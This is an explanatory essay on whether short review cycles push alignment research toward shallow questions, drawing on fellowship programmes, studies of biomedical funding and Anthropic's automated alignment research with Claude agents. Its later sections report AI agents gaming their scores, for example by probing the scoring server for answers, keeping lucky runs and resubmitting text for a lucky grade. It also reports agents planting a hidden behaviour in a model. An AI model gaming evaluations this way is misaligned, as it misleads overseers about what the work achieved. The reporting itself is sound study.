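Length is a less convincing explanation for the choice of question. The mentor's own internship was also three months long, and nobody expected it to produce a finished theory. A fellow today could start on a difficult question and continue it in the extension. This is risky because fellows must apply for the extension before they have any results, and reviewers will look at their work from the main phase. The 80% acceptance rate is reassuring only if it also applies to fellows with few results.

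### Do fellows need something to show employers?

The mentor who criticised the posters thought that fellows' careers benefit most from projects other people can easily judge, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. Fellows' own answers support this. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 30 former fellows credited the programme with strengthening their CV, almost as many as the 32 who credited it with improving their skills. (MATS wrote in its summary that fellows mentioned skills less often than connections and CVs, but its own counts contradict this.) The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful fellows.

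The need to publish can also discourage people from pivoting. Fewer fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme than at the start, whereas the number had risen during the previous summer's programme. MATS suggested that the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly". Someone who drops two ideas after two weeks each has only six of the ten weeks left to produce a paper. Short sprints may therefore help fellows find a better question but make them look less productive at the end of the programme.

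Conference deadlines add to the pressure. During the 2024 extension, papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were due on 22 May, just over seven weeks after the start. MATS observed that such dates shape what fellows work on. These deadlines may be the most effective checkpoints in the programme, but a fellow can meet one by having a paper ready, without asking whether the research is worth another six months.

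Fellows also had less patience for discussions that did not help their projects. MATS offered seven weekly sessions on AI strategy that winter, and about half of the fellows would have preferred fewer. One said that sparing half a day became much harder as deadlines approached. A commenter on Kidd's post expected such sessions to remain unpopular as long as fellows have to compete for extension funding.

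### Or do mentors choose the topics?

Many fellows have limited freedom to choose a shallow or deep question. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned a topic or offered a list. For summer 2026, a cybersecurity stream assigned the direction and left fellows to decide how to pursue it. In another stream, on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI, the mentor and fellows would discuss topics and try to settle on one by the second week.

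MATS influences research topics by choosing the mentors. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. *MATS mentor selection* describes an earlier round in which MATS used advisers' ratings and also tried to keep the research diverse. Advisers may favour the kinds of work they already respect, which would make the attempt at diversity important.

One commenter on Kidd's post accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems and replacing them with people who studied easy but useless ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors. He considered their research important, and said the decision was difficult and took into account the views of experts and former fellows. The commenter conceded that the accusation was low-effort and called MATS the most impressively run organisation they had encountered, but still held it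 responsible for the research it supports and did not think it could pass that responsibility to a committee.

Mentors' choices probably affect the direction of projects more than the length of the programme does, since they influence the research question from the first weeks. The next factor is the need for visible results, which also affects mentors if they want papers from their fellows. The mentor who criticised the posters has tried to reduce this pressure by choosing fellows who would be happy to think for the whole programme, but had no results to report at the time. Even if those fellows do deeper work, it will be hard to tell whether the freedom helped or whether they would have done such work anyway.

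MATS could separate these causes with a small experiment. At the start, it could promise extensions to a random half of the fellows who want one, then have outside researchers rate the depth of each fellow's research question in week four. If the fellows with a guarantee chose deeper questions, the competition for extensions would be part of the problem. If both groups chose equally deep questions under the same mentors, MATS should look first at its choice of mentors, although worries about jobs could still affect both groups.

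### Longer and shorter programmes

Anthropic's four-month fellowship, from which more than 65% of fellows have published, has also drawn criticism for its topics. When Anthropic advertised the programme in the summer of 2025, a reader objected that two papers from the previous round were not mainly about safety. One showed that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer, and the other described a way to train models without human labels. A defender replied that it was acceptable for about one project in six to end up outside safety, because research often leads somewhere unexpected, and asked whether fellows should have to leave such findings unpublished and have nothing to show for months of work. This is a sympathetic argument for publishing, but it also suggests that fellows need visible output in a longer programme with well-known mentors too.

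LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and has small teams write a paper over about three months. According to its recruitment posts, 90% of former participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Apart Research runs weekend sprints, so a team that picks a poor question loses two days. A team can find out in a weekend whether an idea shows early promise, but it has little chance to check an exciting result before presenting it.

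These follow-on rates measure different things. MATS counts fellows who continue, Anthropic counts those who publish, and LASR Labs counts those who work in the field. To compare how well the programmes choose projects, readers would need to know how many early results each one rejected, how many it supported further, and how many of those were still convincing a year or two later.

### What 17 programmes have not measured

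In 2026, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including all four of these. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and none had decided before a cohort began how to measure its success. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work on making AI safe. As with Nanda's scholars, many might have done well without the programme. In an earlier survey of alumni, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The auditor objected to combining the two answers, since someone who says "possibly" might well have published without it.

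The audit recommends comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as suggested earlier for Nanda's sprint. The programmes already have the application scores and could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Because most cohorts are small, several programmes would need to pool their data.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, and does not need to be the only reason they enter it. He also argued against another commenter's suggestion that MATS admit some qualified applicants by lottery, saying that mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor pointed out that comparing past applicants would not affect anyone's place in a future cohort.

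A stronger objection is that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value. In reply to a comment on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, MATS staff thought it plausible that one to five people produced most of a cohort's impact. A comparison near the cut-off would provide little information about them. The auditor answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cut-off. Nobody has the data to settle this.

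The proposed comparison would also miss the issue raised at the poster session, because someone can publish a shallow paper and then get a good job. MATS could study depth by following the applicants it narrowly rejected for an extension. If 75 fellows continue and the acceptance rate is 80%, MATS rejects about 19 applicants per cohort. After three or four cohorts, outside researchers could read the best work from applicants who narrowly passed and narrowly failed, without knowing which was which, and judge how much each piece changed their understanding. If the two groups did equally good work, the extra months would be hard to defend as a way to deepen research, even if they produced more papers.

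## Evidence from biomedical funding and a laboratory experiment

Nobody has measured whether short evaluation cycles make alignment research shallower, but economists have studied a similar complaint about biology. Most academic life scientists in the US depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research. Many of them say its reviewers demand so much preliminary evidence that researchers stick to safe projects.

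In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his application because they thought it had almost no chance of working. The project was a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, and he put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi has said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong data in time. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines whether scientists take more risks of this kind when failure has milder consequences.

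### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders

The economists studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation. HHMI appointed most of them for five years and funded them as individuals, who could change projects at any time. Anyone who lost the appointment received funding for another two years while looking for other support. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and stopped if the reviewers did not renew it.

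HHMI also had a reputation for a lenient first review, and it did end fewer appointments after the first term (15.5%) than after the second (28%). Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. For comparison, they used 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. They estimated each scientist's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory. After removing people who had no good match in the other group, they had 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They gave each prizewinner a weight proportional to

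*p* / (1 − *p*),

so that someone with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

By this method, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% of the field by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. The last figure is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%.

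The investigators also had more failures, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. This is harder to attribute to HHMI simply picking the best scientists, who should have fewer failures. The investigators' papers also had newer subject keywords, which overlapped less with the keywords of their earlier work.

For the first three years, however, the two groups' output was similar. HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only four to five years after appointment, so a review after three years would have found no advantage.

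It is less clear which part of the programme made the difference. HHMI's investigators simultaneously had longer terms, more money, more freedom, better feedback and a more gradual end to funding if they were not renewed. They did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH money. The selection panel may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new, and weighting by past papers cannot fully correct for that. Azoulay and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the programme's incentives but acknowledge that this requires an "interpretive leap".

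### The lemonade-stand experiment

A laboratory experiment can vary incentives and keep everything else the same. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a reasonably profitable recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed nearly the opposite recipe, so people who moved there usually lost money at first.

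Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to one of five pay schemes. Under two of the schemes, the game would end after period 10 if total profit was below 800 francs, the experiment's currency. One of these two also offered 250 francs to anyone whose game ended early.

| Pay scheme | People | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
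| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Last 10 periods, with threat of early end | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Last 10 periods, with threat and compensation | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People did best when they were paid for later success and not penalized for early failure. A fixed wage didn't penalize failure either, but it gave people less reason to search carefully. Only 55% of people on a fixed wage kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for their results in the last ten periods.

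The threat of an early end eliminated the benefit of delayed pay. Compensation appears to restore about half of that benefit, but the final column leaves out people whose games ended early. They made up 18% of the group without compensation and 27% of the group with it. Counting them as not having found the best location lowers the success rates to about 37% and 47%. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after period 10, the threat was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically significant. The better evidence for compensation is that people who had it explored more in the first ten periods, before any games had ended early.

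The pay scheme might also have worked as a hint, since someone who earns nothing for ten periods may guess that they are supposed to experiment. Ederer and Manso therefore showed both schemes to 70 more people and assigned each person one by die roll. Of those paid for the last ten periods, 69% found the best location, compared with 39% of those paid throughout, so the difference did not depend on the hint.

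A simpler game shows why delayed pay can help, and when it doesn't. Thirty people looked for gold over two rounds. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The other was either rich, yielding 100 nuggets every time, or empty. If it has a 35% chance of being rich, someone who tries it first and goes back to the known mountain after a failure can expect

35 + (0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 50) = 102.5 nuggets,

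compared with 100 from the known mountain in both rounds. Exploring is slightly better overall but worse in the first round. It also cost players slightly more, which was enough to make it the poorer choice for those who earned a share of both rounds. Nine of the 30 explored when they were paid for both rounds, and 24 did so when they were paid only for the second.

With a 5% chance that the unknown mountain is rich, exploring yields only 57.5 nuggets. In that version, more than half of the people who were paid only for the second round skipped the first, and an employer would have earned more by paying for both rounds. Tolerance for failure therefore helps only when there are enough good ideas to find.

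*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the lemonade experiment, testing all five schemes with at least 379 people in China and the three without a threat with at least 144 in the US. When the registry entry was last updated in March 2026, the trial was still running and the entry listed no results.

### Renewals and grant length

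*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), the largest recent study of what happens when scientists on NIH grants take risks, examined 103,164 grant cycles that began between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45% of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, using the papers from each cycle, and compared the riskiest tenth of cycles with the safest tenth.

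| Measure of risk | How much less often the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the most- and least-cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| Later work cites the paper but not its sources | 11.1 points |
| New combinations of topics for that scientist (pivoting) | 6.9 points |
| Combinations of topics that nobody else in the area was funded to study | 4.0 points |

Scientists who pivoted fared about equally badly whether or not their original proposal had described the change of topic. Even when reviewers had evidently approved a pivot in advance, the scientists who made it had a lower chance of renewal. On most measures, the penalty was larger for people on their first grant of this kind.

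Risky grants were less likely to be renewed, but grants that used keyword combinations new to all of biomedicine were more likely to be renewed, by about the same amount. Azoulay and Greenblatt conclude that novelty and risk are different. A reviewer can like a fashionable new topic and still reject a scientist whose results vary widely.

These are correlations. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal, and the measures describe the previous cycle's papers, not the new proposal. The study also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which probably include many of the riskiest. Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since risky work fails more often. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally produced papers cited by more patents, which suggests that reviewers held them to too high a standard.

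Unlike the evidence above, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) isolates the length of a grant. Myers and Tham surveyed 4,175 US professors. They offered each one a hypothetical grant of random size, lasting between two and ten years, and asked for the two most important changes it would allow in their research. The options included taking more risk, working faster and moving in new directions.

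Longer grants made professors less likely to choose speed, but had no clear average effect on their willingness to take risks. The exception was professors with tenure, a permanent post. Doubling a grant's length raised their interest in riskier projects by about seven percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant gives little freedom to people who will soon face a decision about their job.

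HHMI has since extended its terms from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risk. By the survey's estimates, two more years would lower the share of professors who choose speed by only about two percentage points. Professors may act differently with a real grant than they say they would with an imaginary one, and only 3.3% of those invited completed the survey. But if the estimates are roughly right, longer terms alone can't explain HHMI's large effects.

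### Project checkpoints and career checkpoints

The studies of incentives mostly vary what happens to people who fail, which matters for the criticism of short cycles in alignment research. A project checkpoint decides whether an idea gets more time, while the researcher keeps their job or funding either way. A career checkpoint decides whether the researcher gets a place, a grant or a job. The two create very different incentives, even when both come after two weeks.

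The gold game shows the difference if a failure in the first round ends the game. Someone who tries the unknown mountain can then expect 35 + 0.35 × 100 = 70 nuggets, and someone who stays with the known one can expect 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. Under the original rules, exploring was the better plan only because a player who failed could go back to the known mountain. Similarly, a researcher whose idea fails a project checkpoint on Friday can start another on Monday, but a career checkpoint removes that option.

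The evidence gives little reason to avoid short cycles between project checkpoints. All participants in the lemonade-stand experiment saw their results after every period, including the group that explored most. HHMI also made it easy to abandon a project quickly, whereas scientists on NIH grants had limited freedom to change course before the next renewal. HHMI investigators therefore had something like a long career horizon with frequent changes of project. A salaried researcher under Google DeepMind's two-week limit could be in a similar position. The limit may still stop good ideas that are slow to show results, and job security does not fix that flaw in the test.

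If a laboratory encourages its staff to drop weak ideas after two weeks but promotes those with the most papers, dropping a project can hurt their chances of promotion. The penalty for pivoting at the NIH is a reason to take this risk seriously, because it affected even scientists whose reviewers had agreed to the pivot. Managers who want people to stop projects early could count a well-explained stop as good work when they decide on promotions.

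The criticism applies more to career checkpoints. An admission sprint, or a fellowship that people leave needing a paper to show employers, resembles the version of the lemonade stand experiment with the threat of an early end. The threat discouraged exploration partly because people could pass the threshold without exploring. The threshold was an average of 80 francs a period, and people who earned a share of all their profits averaged 96, though they explored little. Ederer and Manso note that their prediction depends on this, because the threat might have pushed people to explore if the old recipe had not been good enough to pass.

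The criteria at a career checkpoint therefore matter as much as its timing. Nanda's preference for a well-analysed failure over a weak success should make exploration less risky for his candidates. A few months of funding for people who are turned down should also help; HHMI gave its investigators two years. Record-keeping was poor under a fixed wage, which suggests that organisers should keep evaluation but make the first review lenient and a later one demanding.

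### From biology to language models

HHMI's investigators were already exceptional scientists, typically close to tenure, while many people who face checkpoints in alignment research are newcomers. The survey suggests that newcomers would respond less to longer funding, because they still have to find a permanent job. The NIH data suggest that reviewers are also harder on newcomers who take risks. A longer fellowship might therefore change little unless employers changed what they look for.

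None of these studies includes a cycle as short as two weeks. The advantage of HHMI's investigators took four to five years to appear. It might appear much sooner in alignment research, where a researcher with fast experiments may test and discard more ideas in two weeks than some biologists can in a year. But it might take just as long if the delay came from learning a new field and building a team.

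The studies' measures of success also fit alignment research poorly. A highly cited paper on language models may do nothing to make them safer, and useful safety work sometimes appears only as a blog post or a change to a company's internal tests. Ederer and Manso also designed their lemonade-stand experiment so that a better strategy existed and did not change over the 20 periods. Language models change so quickly that a finding may be out of date before a five-year appointment ends. HHMI's long terms are therefore riskier to adopt for alignment researchers than its other protections, such as the freedom to change projects and the support after a failed review.

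## Short exploration by AI agents in Anthropic's automated alignment research

AI agents can now try hundreds of research ideas in a few days, whereas people in the lemonade-stand experiment had 20 periods to look for a better recipe. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. They scored far higher than two human researchers had after seven days. But Anthropic found no clear improvement when it tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model.

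### A problem with a single score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and the goal is for the strong model to outperform the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", which is

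(student with weak labels − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 means the student trained on weak labels is right 70% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97. They worked for 800 hours in total, equal to 20 weeks of work for one person, and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods and had far fewer hours, but it still shows that agents can now do a lot of exploration in five days.

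Each training run took less than two hours, and Perez becomes wary of an experiment when it takes more than a day. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems have no such measure.

### How the agents chose and dropped ideas

Each agent received a different, intentionally vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could download one another's code. When the agents had no separate starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

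More detailed guidance did not help. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many were similar, and many that sounded convincing failed in practice. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence from proposal to full training. When they could choose their own steps, they de-risked an idea by testing its underlying assumption in a quick, small experiment, and started full training only if the assumption held. These observations come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

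Wen and colleagues also compared the agents with automated search methods that keep or discard ideas by score alone. If a bad setting makes training unstable, such a method may discard the whole approach. An agent can find the problem in the training logs, correct the setting and try again. Steinhardt recommends this kind of diagnosis before ruling out an idea.

### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On a task that required judging whether computer programs worked, agents ran the programs. Others trained the same method repeatedly from different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

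None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using them. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. A limit that low would also have removed most of the agents' feedback.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks in maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the best human-tuned method's coding score. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

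Wen and colleagues also ran a more expensive test with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. They chose a method that had scored 0.78 in the original search. It combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own guesses, according to how reliable each seems, and trains the student on the combined labels. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

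The method failed this trial, which served as a checkpoint between short exploration and scaling up. The failure is a good reason not to use the method in production yet, but it is weak evidence against the agents' other ideas because the researchers tried only one method. They also obtained Sonnet 4's guesses in only one way, by making it choose between two answers, and those guesses contained too little information to correct the labels.

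The method that failed on coding had a similar weakness, since it relied on the student's own predictions, which were poor on that task. Before another trial of this kind, researchers could measure the accuracy of the large model's guesses on a few hundred labelled examples, without training anything. If the accuracy was poor, they would know to change how they ask for the guesses.

### A second study with more checks

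*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) put more checks between the search and the final result. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, such as sycophancy and deception. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method received about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The score combined several public tests, and a method got zero unless it improved every one of them. Agents also had to describe each method before they saw its result, and could not edit the description afterwards.

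For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one test, their gains did not carry over, which supports using several proxy tasks at a checkpoint.

The checks still missed some side effects. Instruction-following got worse with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops reliably from chance. Short tests keep exploration quick, but somebody has to run larger ones before using a method in a product.

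Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. For the seven failures the researchers addressed, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test or revise their proposals, whereas the agents learned from every result. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of fast feedback than of who has better ideas. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

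### More ideas to test and more results to judge

An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. For less than $1,200, the agents could test roughly 150 methods for one failure.

At this price, researchers don't need to choose carefully which methods to try. Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for weak research taste. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) likewise proposes letting models try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones several times.

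The repetition is essential because a larger search also produces more lucky results. If all the methods are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the best of five will score on average about 1.2 standard errors above its true value, and the best of 150 about 2.6. Researchers who screen more ideas therefore need a stricter second test, on data not used in the search.

Judging results and choosing questions will also take a larger share of the work. Leike wrote in January 2026 that decisions based on taste took only a very small fraction of his colleagues' research time. If those decisions take 10% of the time and agents make everything else ten times faster, a 100-hour project takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, and people spend more than half of that on judgement. Even if the other work took no time, the project would still take ten hours.

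People may also find it harder to judge the results. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six agents produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. One researcher thought a run had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had copied a competitor and another had resubmitted nearly identical work to benefit from noise in the scoring. In another run, the language the agents used to describe their work became harder to understand over time.

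A further difficulty is that copies of one model may share the same mistakes, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. If ten papers by such agents all concluded that a new model is safe, they could be much weaker evidence than ten papers by independent groups. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents.

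Agents are not yet good at choosing between research questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The models picked the one an experienced researcher preferred 41–60% of the time, while other researchers' ratings agreed with that preference 77% of the time. But the test includes only pairs on which that researcher had a strong, confident preference. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so people may not choose well either.

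People still seem to contribute most by deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the August result, where human ideas gave the agents no advantage once the tests existed. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) expects the main bottleneck to be turning vague concerns into precise questions, and recommends funding people who do this well rather than those who mainly run experiments.

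### When agents give up too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that had no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, and an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results.

One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, when the first of its three methods gave some positive results. The other considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and never started over, although it had about 110 hours left. Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both began with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a weak test, and ended up with a less interesting one.

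Google DeepMind's two-week limit is meant to stop people from persisting too long, but these agents gave up too early. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum of 48 hours before writing but let another agent waive it. A firmer minimum might help. It might also help to add a checkpoint where an agent that doesn't know about the failed attempts retests the most ambitious idea with better data.

The evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, when they repeated one of the projects with another company's model, it made many of the same mistakes.

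Agents can do good work without a useful score. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, agents tried to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their first attempts reached the maximum score, so they invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods. The researchers considered this run by far the most successful. But when agents had to write a blog post that another model graded, they made about 150 submissions, mostly changed the wording, and then resubmitted the same text in the hope of a lucky grade. The agents could test the outcome of the first task themselves, which may explain the difference.

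### Can agents make slow questions fast?

Agents can considerably speed up research on questions that require trying many methods. In Anthropic's April study, agents finished 800 hours of work in five days, more than one person could do in a two-week sprint. Researchers who work with agents also save time. The *Notes* (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, include an argument by Thomas Kwa that coding agents plausibly make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as fast.

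Agents help less when each experiment is slow and depends on the previous one. In two weeks, nine agents could complete 36 three-day training runs, compared with four for a single agent, but they could still learn from only four rounds of results. Chen and colleagues expect this to matter for alignment because some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. They worry that progress on such failures will fall behind progress in AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

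Agents probably make some slow questions quick enough to answer in a sprint, while also increasing the incentive to choose questions whose answers can be scored. Both of Anthropic's studies used problems on which researchers could already measure progress. Wen and colleagues hope that handing such problems to agents will free people for vaguer and riskier ones. This will happen only if laboratories give people that time instead of assigning them to check the agents' growing output. A laboratory could record how many hours its researchers spend on questions that can't be scored before and after it introduces agents. If that number falls, the agents are making the bias towards quick results worse, even if they test many ideas.
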